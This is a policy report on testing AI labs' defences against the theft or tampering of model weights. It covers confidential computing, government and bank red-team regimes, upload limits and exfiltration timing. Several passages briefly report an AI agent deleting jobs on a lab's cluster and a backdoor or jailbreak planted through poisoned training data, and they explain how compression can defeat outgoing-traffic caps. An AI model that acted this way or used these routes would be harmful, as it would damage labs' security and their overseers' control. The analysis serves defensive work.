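Confidential computing could reduce how much a lab has to take on trust. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a normal processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Someone who controls the machine can then read it from memory. In confidential computing, the processor keeps the data in a protected area that the provider's software can't read. For model weights it works roughly as follows:

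1. The lab sends encrypted weights to the provider's machine.
2. The processor measures the software that has started in its protected area and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The lab checks the signature and confirms that the software is a version it has approved.
4. Only then does the lab release the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

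With confidential computing, a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, or a hacker who had taken over its management software, would see only encrypted data. In 2024, RAND recommended the technique for protecting model weights, and Nvidia has built it into its main AI chips since the H100.

However, the protection depends on the chip maker and is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's attestation as well. Most hackers lack the physical access this attack requires, but the provider's technicians have it, and they are among the people confidential computing is supposed to guard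 against.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect a lab from its own mistakes. An intruder who takes over the lab account that approves software can approve a program that copies the weights out. Labs that use confidential computing therefore have less need to test the provider's side and more need to test their own approval process.

### How far the Pentagon's experience applies

The Pentagon is one of the world's largest buyers, yet it spent years asking for access to its suppliers' infrastructure. It obtained a law and favourable contract terms, but carried out its first recorded test under that law roughly a year and a half later. It had been unable to test because other companies owned the machines, kept their designs private and had other customers to protect.

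The finding partly applies to frontier AI developers. The same cause exists at any lab that rents its computing power, so it applies strongly to OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have better terms than the published rules, but nobody outside can confirm it. The finding applies much less to Google DeepMind, and to Meta and xAI where they use their own data centres. Well-built confidential computing would weaken the finding for labs that rent, mainly where the threat is a remote intruder at the provider.

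AI labs that rent cloud machines share the Pentagon's gap in knowledge, which limits what they can claim after a successful test. A lab can follow RAND's advice and try to exfiltrate its own weights by every route that starts in its own network, but it would need the provider's help to try the routes that start with the provider's staff. The Pentagon's experience doesn't show that commercial clouds are insecure, and Microsoft's failure in 2023 is only one case.

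## Who can order a test of a privately owned company

No US agency appears to have the power to order a red-team attack on an AI company's network, and a lab can refuse to let the government test it. Military commands and federal agencies cannot refuse such tests, so some of what the government's tests achieved may have depended on their being compulsory. A cloud provider can likewise refuse to let a lab test the provider's side of the cloud.

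### What the law gives a government tester

The Pentagon's test office doesn't need the consent of the programmes it oversees. By law, its director can access any Defense Department records they consider necessary, and a major weapons programme can't move to full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2021 gave CISA the power to search civilian agencies' networks without notice.

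The law guarantees that someone outside the tested organisation knows about a flaw and can ask about it again the following year. It does not force anyone to repair the flaw, and some weapon programmes left known flaws open.

A private lab decides whether to be tested, what the testers may attack and how long they have. It pays the testers and normally owns the report. If the results are bad, the lab can fix the problems, commission a second opinion or do nothing, and outsiders would not be able to tell which it had done.

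### What a test by consent involves

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A red team's attack is legal because the owner has agreed to it, so the document that sets the scope of a test is also the testers' legal protection.

It can be unclear who has the authority to permit a test. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to break in, but the county sheriff disputed the state's authority to permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A lab can likewise authorise attacks only on what it controls. A foreign intelligence service could also attack a data-labelling vendor or an employee's home computer, but the lab can't authorise testers to do the same.

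The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but an agency still needs a power from another law, or the company's consent, to enter a company's network. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people who do security research in good faith, although a company can still sue them.

Liability is a larger worry for a lab than for most companies because one mistake during a test could be very expensive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that attacking a live training run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. A private testing firm can cover this risk with a contract and insurance. A government team is harder to hold responsible, because a company can sue the United States only where Congress has allowed it, and the law protects officials' policy judgements from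 many such claims. A lab would therefore want a written agreement about damage before letting the team in.

A successful test also exposes the lab's secrets, and a private testing firm may work for the lab's rivals. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information. Industry still sees gaps in these protections. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asked a House subcommittee for clearer guidance on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, and on when it could become public (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

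Security clearances also complicate the use of government testers. A team that draws on classified information about foreign attackers may produce a report that only cleared people can read, and the engineers who have to make the repairs may not be cleared. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, and non-citizens can't normally get a clearance.

### The incentive to choose a gentle tester

A company that picks its own tester can pick one that won't find much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this could happen without dishonesty. An evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it is checking. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the mechanism is still plausible.

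There is good experimental evidence from pollution auditing that auditors report more accurately when a regulator assigns, pays and checks them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Economists led by Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants reduced their pollution.

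The comparison is limited because the plants had no use for an accurate reading, while a lab that hires a weak red team leaves its own models easier to steal. The lab therefore has some reason to want the truth as long as the report stays inside the company. It has a stronger incentive to choose a gentle tester when the report must also satisfy someone else, such as a board, a regulator or the White House. A rule that requires a test but sets no requirements for the tester could therefore produce worse tests than those labs now commission for themselves.

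### Banks are private too

Banks are the best evidence that private ownership does not rule out official testing. They have shareholders, trade secrets and live systems that must not fail, yet several governments have testers attack bank networks.

The Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme for testing financial firms' cyber defences, in 2014. Regulators ask an important financial firm to take part, and the firm hires two companies from an accredited list. One researches which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they work. The other imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems, while only a small group of the firm's staff knows about the test. The regulators agree the scope, receive the results and follow the repairs. A firm could in theory refuse, but the regulators supervise it and can use formal powers against it.

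The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Each country decided whether and how to adopt it. An official test manager follows each exercise, and the authority can refuse to attest that the test met the standard. This somewhat discourages a bank from choosing an easy test, because the authority might not recognize it.

The EU then made such tests compulsory for the most important firms through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Authorities select the firms, which must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The test covers critical functions on live systems, and under the detailed rules the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Firms may sometimes use their own staff as testers, but every third test must use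 outsiders, and the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders. Testers must have insurance against the damage they might do.

| Regime | Who decides that a test happens | Who picks the testers | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program | The test office, at Congress's direction | The Pentagon | Every year, mostly during exercises | Commands, Pentagon leaders and Congress; the public gets a summary |
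| CBEST | UK regulators | The firm, from an accredited list | Every few years, as regulators decide | The firm and its regulators; the public gets a summary |
| TIBER-EU | National authorities and the firm | The firm, to the framework's standards | Varies by country | The firm and the authority |
| DORA | EU and national authorities | The firm, within legal limits | Normally at least every three years | The firm; the authority gets a summary and the repair plan |
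| US AI lab | The lab | The lab | As the lab chooses | Whoever the lab tells |

In all three financial schemes, the bank still hires its own testers. To limit the risk that it picks lenient ones, the schemes set rules on who qualifies, require an official to agree the scope of the test, and give an authority access to the findings. The Gujarat trial went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, so the bank schemes probably reduce the risk without removing it.

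Under DORA, a bank whose critical functions run on a cloud provider's machines must get the provider to take part in the test. If a separate test for one bank could harm the provider's other customers, several banks can share a pooled test, and the provider hires an outside tester to run it. At least on paper, this answers the objection about other customers that helped delay the Pentagon's cloud tests.

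The Bank of England's summary for 2025, which draws on 13 CBEST tests, lists familiar weaknesses: badly configured or unpatched systems, weak passwords and carelessly stored credentials, overly broad access rights, poor detection of intruders, and staff who fell for deception. It doesn't name the firms or show how many had each weakness. There seems to be no comparably detailed EU-wide summary, and compulsory testing under DORA is too recent to have much of a public record.

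These results strengthen the case that the government's technical findings apply to private companies. Banks have large security budgets, strong reasons to protect themselves and more than a decade of official testing, yet testers still find much the same failures as CISA's teams did. Big banks are an imperfect comparison for AI labs, since they run a lot of old software and most labs don't. The repeated findings also don't show that testing is ineffective, because regulators test different firms from year to year.

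Regulators can test banks because a bank needs permission to operate and can lose it. No AI lab needs a licence to train a model, so nobody has similar power over the lab, and this matters much more than its private ownership.

### Model tests under government agreements

The US government tests AI labs' products through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that has agreements with five companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

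These evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software. The published descriptions don't give CAISI permission to attack the network where the company keeps the model, so a lab could pass every evaluation and still have its weights stolen. Still, the agreements show that labs will give government testers access to sensitive products on negotiated terms.

An executive order of June 2026 has the wider stated aim of working with the private sector to harden information systems and protect American intellectual property from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But the testing programme it created again covers models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA),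 which intercepts foreign communications and also protects government networks, helps run the programme, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

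1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a timeline for the technical controls by that date, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date.

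Like the government's system, the structure separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them and gives both a route to the top of the organisation. But the auditor's task, in the White House's words, is "to monitor model safety", and the accord mentions cybersecurity mainly as something a model might threaten. An auditor could satisfy the accord without trying to phish an employee or copy a file of weights. Model safety and protection against intruders do overlap somewhat, because the permissions and monitoring that keep an AI agent out of other systems can also slow a human intruder, and a thorough auditor might examine them.

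The accord also lacks most of the protections in the bank schemes. As Desai notes, it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no binding deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls this sort of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

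Congress has not filled the gap. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in mid-September that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to make independent audits of models compulsory, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Even the coalition's letter, which asked for audits of models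 and AI development, did not specifically call for test attacks on company networks.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require a red-team test of a developer's network or set a minimum level of security.

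SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of model weights as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied the weights, the theft would probably not qualify, at least until someone used the copy to hurt people.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. That chapter's security measures include frequent red-teaming of network and physical security, bug bounties, and outside reviews where a company lacks the expertise. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same goal.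 Signatories also commit to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office.

This is the closest thing to an official expectation that a lab will have testers attack its own network. The lab still hires the testers and sets the scope, and no official follows the test, as one would at a bank. The AI Office can evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help, but that power, like CAISI's agreements, covers the model rather than the lab's network.

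### A proposal for intelligence-agency red teams

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the government itself attack AI companies' infrastructure as a test. Their main concern is tampering, in which an intruder might secretly alter a model to serve the intruder's interests. Such an attack starts the same way as a theft, since in both cases the intruder has to get into the network and reach the systems that hold or train the model.

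Banerjee and Aarne would split the work in two. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialist private firms would then assume the break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt a model on separate test equipment. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two tasks because few teams are good at both. They concede that test equipment is less realistic than a live training run.

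The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or designated as critical infrastructure. Detailed results would be classified, but all participants would receive anonymised lessons.

The proposal cites as a precedent Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the shock helped lead to what became US Cyber Command. The example supports the idea that a realistic test can persuade an institution to act when warnings have not. However, the Pentagon could order tests of its own networks, whereas the proposal depends on volunteers for its first two years.

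Conflicts of interest are probably the most serious objection. The NSA is a customer of the labs, but it also evaluates their models and breaks into foreign networks. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants "access to all the models". Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos to probe the defences of US military networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency might prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or save it for intelligence work, and a lab could fairly ask for a promise that it will be told about everything found in its own systems.

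The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the objection. After the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. A lab in such a dispute has reason to fear that the government would use a bad test result as leverage.

Putting a different agency in charge would reduce the conflict of interest. Banerjee and Aarne would allow the Department of Homeland Security to establish the programme, and CISA, which is part of that department, already tests private operators at their request. CISA could borrow attackers from the intelligence agencies while keeping control of the scope and the report. Some conflict would remain, because the borrowed staff would still work for agencies with other interests.

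A second worry is that the government would gain access to a lab's secrets. A team that proves it can steal the weights has come close to holding a copy. The testers can avoid most of this risk by placing a dummy file of the same size beside the real one and trying to steal that, much as CISA's teams sent out mock data. They would still learn about the company's design and code. Anonymising the lessons also works less well with three to five participants than it would with hundreds of banks, because a remark about an unusual chip or cloud arrangement could identify the company.

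Classifying the results hides a lab's weaknesses from attackers, but it also keeps customers, investors and most legislators from learning whether the lab failed. Congress receives the Pentagon's classified reports as well as the public ones, and a programme for labs could copy that arrangement.

Skilled testers are scarce, but a government could probably find enough of them to test each lab every three years. If five labs each faced 12 weeks of active attack, the minimum in the EU's bank tests, that schedule would take about 20 team-weeks a year. This is a modest load even for a government that has trouble keeping its best operators, though preparation and repair checks would add to it. Testing all five labs every year would take 60 team-weeks, more than one team could supply.

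Some people accept the need for government help but would start with something other than testing. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies lack the tools and authority to counter state attackers alone, and recommends shared intelligence, voluntary guidelines and critical-infrastructure status for the industry. Meserole likewise told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions, but also counted red-teaming among the basic practices for securing frontier AI. Sharing intelligence is cheaper and less intrusive than a test, and a lab can learn from it what attackers are doing, but it can't learn whether its own staff would notice them.

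The government's most realistic way to compel a test is through a contract, because it can attach a testing clause to a purchase without a general law on AI labs. The Pentagon's experience with cloud providers suggests that such a clause takes a long time to produce a test. The clause also binds only a company that wants the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a lab may refuse the government's terms, and a lab that sells mostly to businesses and consumers could decide that federal sales aren't worth accepting the tests.

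## Keeping a mission going versus keeping a file from being copied

The Pentagon tests its commands mainly to find out whether they could still do their jobs during a cyberattack. An AI lab also has to keep operating, but an attacker could copy its most valuable file without disrupting its work. Some of the military's results are therefore less useful to a lab than they look, while others matter more to a lab than to a command.

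### How the Pentagon assures a mission

Pentagon policy defines mission assurance broadly, so that it covers everything a mission depends on, including people, buildings and suppliers as well as networks. For cyberattacks, the work has three steps:

1. Planners list the command's essential tasks and the systems that each task needs.
2. When a red team gains control of a system, assessors work out what a real attacker could have done with it and how that would have affected the tasks.
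3. Assessors judge whether the command could "fight through", which means carrying on in spite of the damage, and how well it recovered.

Suppose a transport command has to deliver supplies within five days, and a red team takes over its scheduling database. The cyber effect is that an attacker could alter the schedule, and the mission effect is that supplies would then go to the wrong airfield. If the staff notice, switch to a backup list and deliver on the sixth day, they have fought through the attack with a one-day delay. The same break-in on a database of canteen menus would have almost no mission effect.

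DOT&E considers "mission rehearsals" the best occasions for judging this, because in them a command practises a whole operation it might have to carry out. Indo-Pacific Command led the move to such rehearsals in fiscal 2023. Even then, commanders rarely allowed the worst damage on live networks, so DOT&E also designed wargames in which leaders could practise working with badly degraded systems.

Mission assurance covers secrets to some extent, because a leak can disrupt a mission. For example, an enemy who has read the delivery plan can ambush the convoy. But a command that learns of the leak can change the plan.

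### A theft that interrupts nothing

According to DOT&E, successful cyber defence requires preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. All four apply to the theft of model weights, but the last three change a great deal.

| Action | Attack that disrupts a mission | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the attacker away from the systems a task needs | Keep the attacker away from every copy of the weights |
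| Detect | Staff may notice that something has stopped working | Everything may keep working |
| Respond | Contain the damage and switch to a backup | Cut the connection before the whole file has left |
| Recover | Restore the systems and resume the task | Remove the intruder, who keeps the copy |

The damage from a disruptive attack helps defenders notice it. Anthropic noticed the AI agent that deleted jobs on its cluster only because of the damage, as ai.rud.is pointed out. If the agent had copied files instead, nobody would have found anything missing.

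A lab also can't take back a stolen copy or switch it off; at most, it can recognise it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record when and where a copy existed. The marks survived further training, so they could help a lab prove that a model it came across was stolen. The paper did not test whether a thief could remove them on purpose. A watermark would also be little help against a foreign government that ran its copy on a closed network, where the lab would never see it.

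Fighting through can be the wrong response to a theft. Assessors hope a command will keep operating during an attack, but a lab that keeps all its connections open while it investigates may leave the thief a way to send the file out.

A command's good recovery is therefore weak evidence about how a similar organisation would cope with theft. The command might restore its systems within hours and continue its mission, but if the intruder had already spent a month inside, a lab in the same position could have lost the file it needed to protect. The findings on early detection are more useful. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that several commands had become better at detecting and responding to threats quickly, and that they stopped red teams short of their objectives more often than before. DOT&E did not publish the share of attacks stopped in time, which is probably the figure a lab would most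 want to know.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

The size of the weights gives defenders some time. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte", so a model of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, is a reasonable example. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.
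- At 10 megabits per second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

Both times are short compared with how long CISA's team stayed inside the networks it tested. The team spent three months in the multi-site operator's network and five months in the federal agency's without the defenders stopping it. Even at the slower speed, an intruder could send almost five complete copies in three months. To make a single copy take three months, a lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 2 megabits per second.

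The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders because an intruder has to find and reach the weights before copying them. At one operator, CISA's team needed about two weeks to take over the central directory, and a lab's weights should be harder to reach than that directory. But even if reaching them took two of the three months, the remaining month would be enough to copy them.

Fast defenders can cut off a thief before much of the file is copied. The water utility that CISA tested in 2026 isolated three infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. In 20 minutes, a thief sending data at 100 megabits per second would get 15 gigabytes, less than 1% of the file.

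### Limits on outgoing traffic

A lab can limit how fast data leaves its servers. The idea of using the weights' size as a defence goes back at least to 2024, when Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the data that leaves the servers running a model. A cap on the only way out works whatever the method of attack, even if the thief controls every computer behind the cap.

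Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published that May, describes "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the environments that hold its weights. The company had introduced more than 100 new controls and singled this one out as experimental. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. Anthropic said its security systems could block unusual traffic that suggested a theft. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company, which also helped them detect intruders. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

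In February 2026, Anthropic described the benefit more modestly, as making large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". The limits were still on its list of controls in August. The 2025 and February descriptions don't give the actual speed, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for Anthropic's own models.

A delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the theft during it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which defenders have the same chance *p* of catching the thief each day. If the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. For the two-terabyte example, this gives:

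| Chance of catching the thief each day | Thief's chance of success at 100 megabits per second | Thief's chance of success at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 82% | 14% |

Making the limit on outgoing data ten times tighter barely reduces the chance of theft if the attacker has a 0.1% chance of being caught each day, which is what Brown and colleagues assumed for a careful attacker. If the daily chance is 10%, the same change makes a likely theft unlikely. The model is crude because it uses the same daily chance however much data the thief sends, and sending more probably makes a thief easier to catch.

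A cap could work without anyone watching if it were low enough. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce one that prevents theft "even if attempts go undetected". A cap of about 0.25 megabits per second would make the theft of two terabytes take two years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. Thiergart and colleagues note that their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That condition is easier to meet for a model that only the lab's researchers use than for one with millions of customers.

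### Room for the customers

Customers' answers have to pass through the same exit, so a public service can't set its limit very low. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. Sending that much takes about 93 megabits per second on average, close to the faster speed in the example. A reader's reply suggested 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre, which would require a higher limit. Images, sound and video need far more capacity than text.

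A lab can tighten the limit by compressing its answers before sending them. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to losslessly compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size. For a service that sends only text, this would turn the 100-megabit case into the 10-megabit one.

They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the limit improves its answer by asking a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, so only the ten answers have to cross. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, much of the gain came from the small model rechecking its own work. The method is too unreliable for a public service, but two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, so at least one lab seems interested in much tighter limits.

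A tight limit also makes theft more visible. A thief who used the whole connection would block customers' answers, and the lab would soon hear about it. To avoid notice, the thief would have to use only the spare capacity. If a lab kept 10% of a 100-megabit connection spare, the theft would take 18.5 days. Monitoring the health of the service, which any lab does for its customers, therefore also helps protect the weights.

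### Changing the assumptions

Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could compress the weights by 16 to 100 times, reducing the time for a theft from months to days in their scenarios. An attacker can compress the model more heavily than a lab can, because the attacker can use computing power to repair the copy afterwards, while the lab needs the model it serves to run efficiently all the time.

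| Assumption | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two terabytes, uncompressed | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| Ten terabytes, uncompressed | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Two terabytes, compressed 16 times | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Two terabytes, compressed 100 times | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Two terabytes through four exits at once | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| Half of a two-terabyte file | 22 hours | 9.3 days |

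A thief who could compress the weights 16-fold would more than cancel the benefit of a limit ten times tighter, but it is uncertain whether this would work on a frontier model. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers), which lost less than two percentage points on a general knowledge test. A model with 7 billion parameters lost 22 points at roughly tenfold compression, although the researchers put much less effort into repairing it. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress but did not fully test one.

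The row with four exits represents a lab that keeps the weights in four data centres, each with its own cap. A cap restricts only the traffic that passes through it, so every additional copy gives a thief another way out. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

Interrupting a theft halfway is worthwhile because a thief with half of the file probably can't run the model, but the thief may return for the rest. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They could undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

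None of this protects small secrets such as training methods, which, as RAND notes, can leak from a screen that someone else can see.

### When a lab does have a mission to assure

The military's approach fits much better when an attacker wants to damage a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two such attacks: sabotage, which makes the model less capable, and subversion, which plants harmful behaviour in it, such as a backdoor that a particular phrase activates.

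Sabotage of a training run is very similar to an attack on a mission. The run fails or produces a worse model, and the lab can go back to a checkpoint saved before the damage. The important questions are how soon the staff notice, how much work they lose and whether they can resume, and a mission assessment would cover all three. Banerjee and Aarne think performance tests can detect sabotage fairly easily. They also consider sabotage unlikely at AI's present level, but expect states to become more interested in it as AI becomes central to weapons.

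Subversion resembles both theft and sabotage. Like theft, it can remain hidden while the service runs normally. It may not require a break-in. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safety training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

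Unlike a theft, though, subversion can be repaired. The lab can withdraw the model, remove the bad data and train again, provided it has kept clean checkpoints and a record of which data it used. The consequences may be harder to repair. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, an AI company takes nine months to discover that spies have subverted its coding model, and its customers then have to replace the software they wrote with it.

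In policy proposals from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) put theft and malicious modification of model weights in the same category of "critical safety incident". That makes sense for deciding what a company must report, but the two need different preparation because a backup helps only against modification.

Military use brings a lab even closer to having a mission. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a version of its models called Claude Gov, which ran in Amazon's clouds for Secret and Top Secret information. All its users had security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did with it. If a command's planners rely on such a model, an outage or a hidden change to it could disrupt the command's work. The model then belongs on the command's list of essential systems, and assessors would want to know how the staff would manage without it. In fiscal 2023, the Pentagon's test office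 was already arranging for red teams to practise attacking AI models.

### What a lab's list would contain

Mission assurance starts with a list of essential tasks, which a lab could write. Thiergart and colleagues come close to one in their draft standard. They adapt a general NIST security control that leaves a blank for an organisation's "missions and/or business functions", and fill in the blank with the work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and inference. But they were deciding which work belongs in the most isolated part of the network, so they did not rank the functions or consider how long a lab could go without each one.

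A list for keeping a lab running might include these entries:

| Function | What the lab would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | Which customers can't wait |
| Training new models | How much work it can afford to lose, and which checkpoints it trusts |
| Running safety filters and monitors | Whether the service should stop when they fail |
| Cancelling keys and closing connections | Who can do this at night without asking |
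| Keeping logs and records of training data | How far back an investigation might need to go |

The entry on safety filters might have shortened the eleven months that Anthropic's vendors worked without biological filters, because someone would have had a reason to check regularly that the filters were on.

It is unclear whether any lab has published a list like this. Anthropic's 2025 report identifies assets to protect, chiefly the weights, but also cloud systems, other intellectual property and customer data. It does not rank the work that has to continue. Labs may well have private plans, since large business customers often ask their suppliers how they would handle an outage.

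Keeping the weights secret doesn't fit in the table of tasks that a lab can pause and resume, because it is a condition that sometimes has to override those tasks. At 100 megabits per second, a thief can copy another 45 gigabytes for each hour the lab delays, a little over 2% of a two-terabyte file. Closing the connection would stop the theft but could also stop the service, so the lab needs to decide in advance who may order the closure and how much evidence they need. The decision is harder for a lab with military customers, because a command may be relying on that connection.

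## How much effort a thief would spend on one set of weights

A cap on outgoing traffic that stops a hobbyist may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, so a lab needs some idea of who will try to steal its weights and how much effort they will spend. Intelligence services don't publish their plans, and the most detailed public substitute is an assessment for which RAND asked experts what attackers of different sizes could do.

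### Five sizes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* divides attackers into five classes by the resources they would commit to a single operation. Security levels SL1 to SL5 are meant to stop these attackers.

| Attacker | Staff | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
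| Crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state groups | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical break-ins | A year | $10 million |
| Top states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they already have access, and RAND thinks a solid defence against them costs about as much as one against a syndicate.

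According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 large operations a year. A lab could therefore be the target of 100 people working for a year even if it isn't any state's highest priority.

### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing an employee or sending soldiers to seize the building. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

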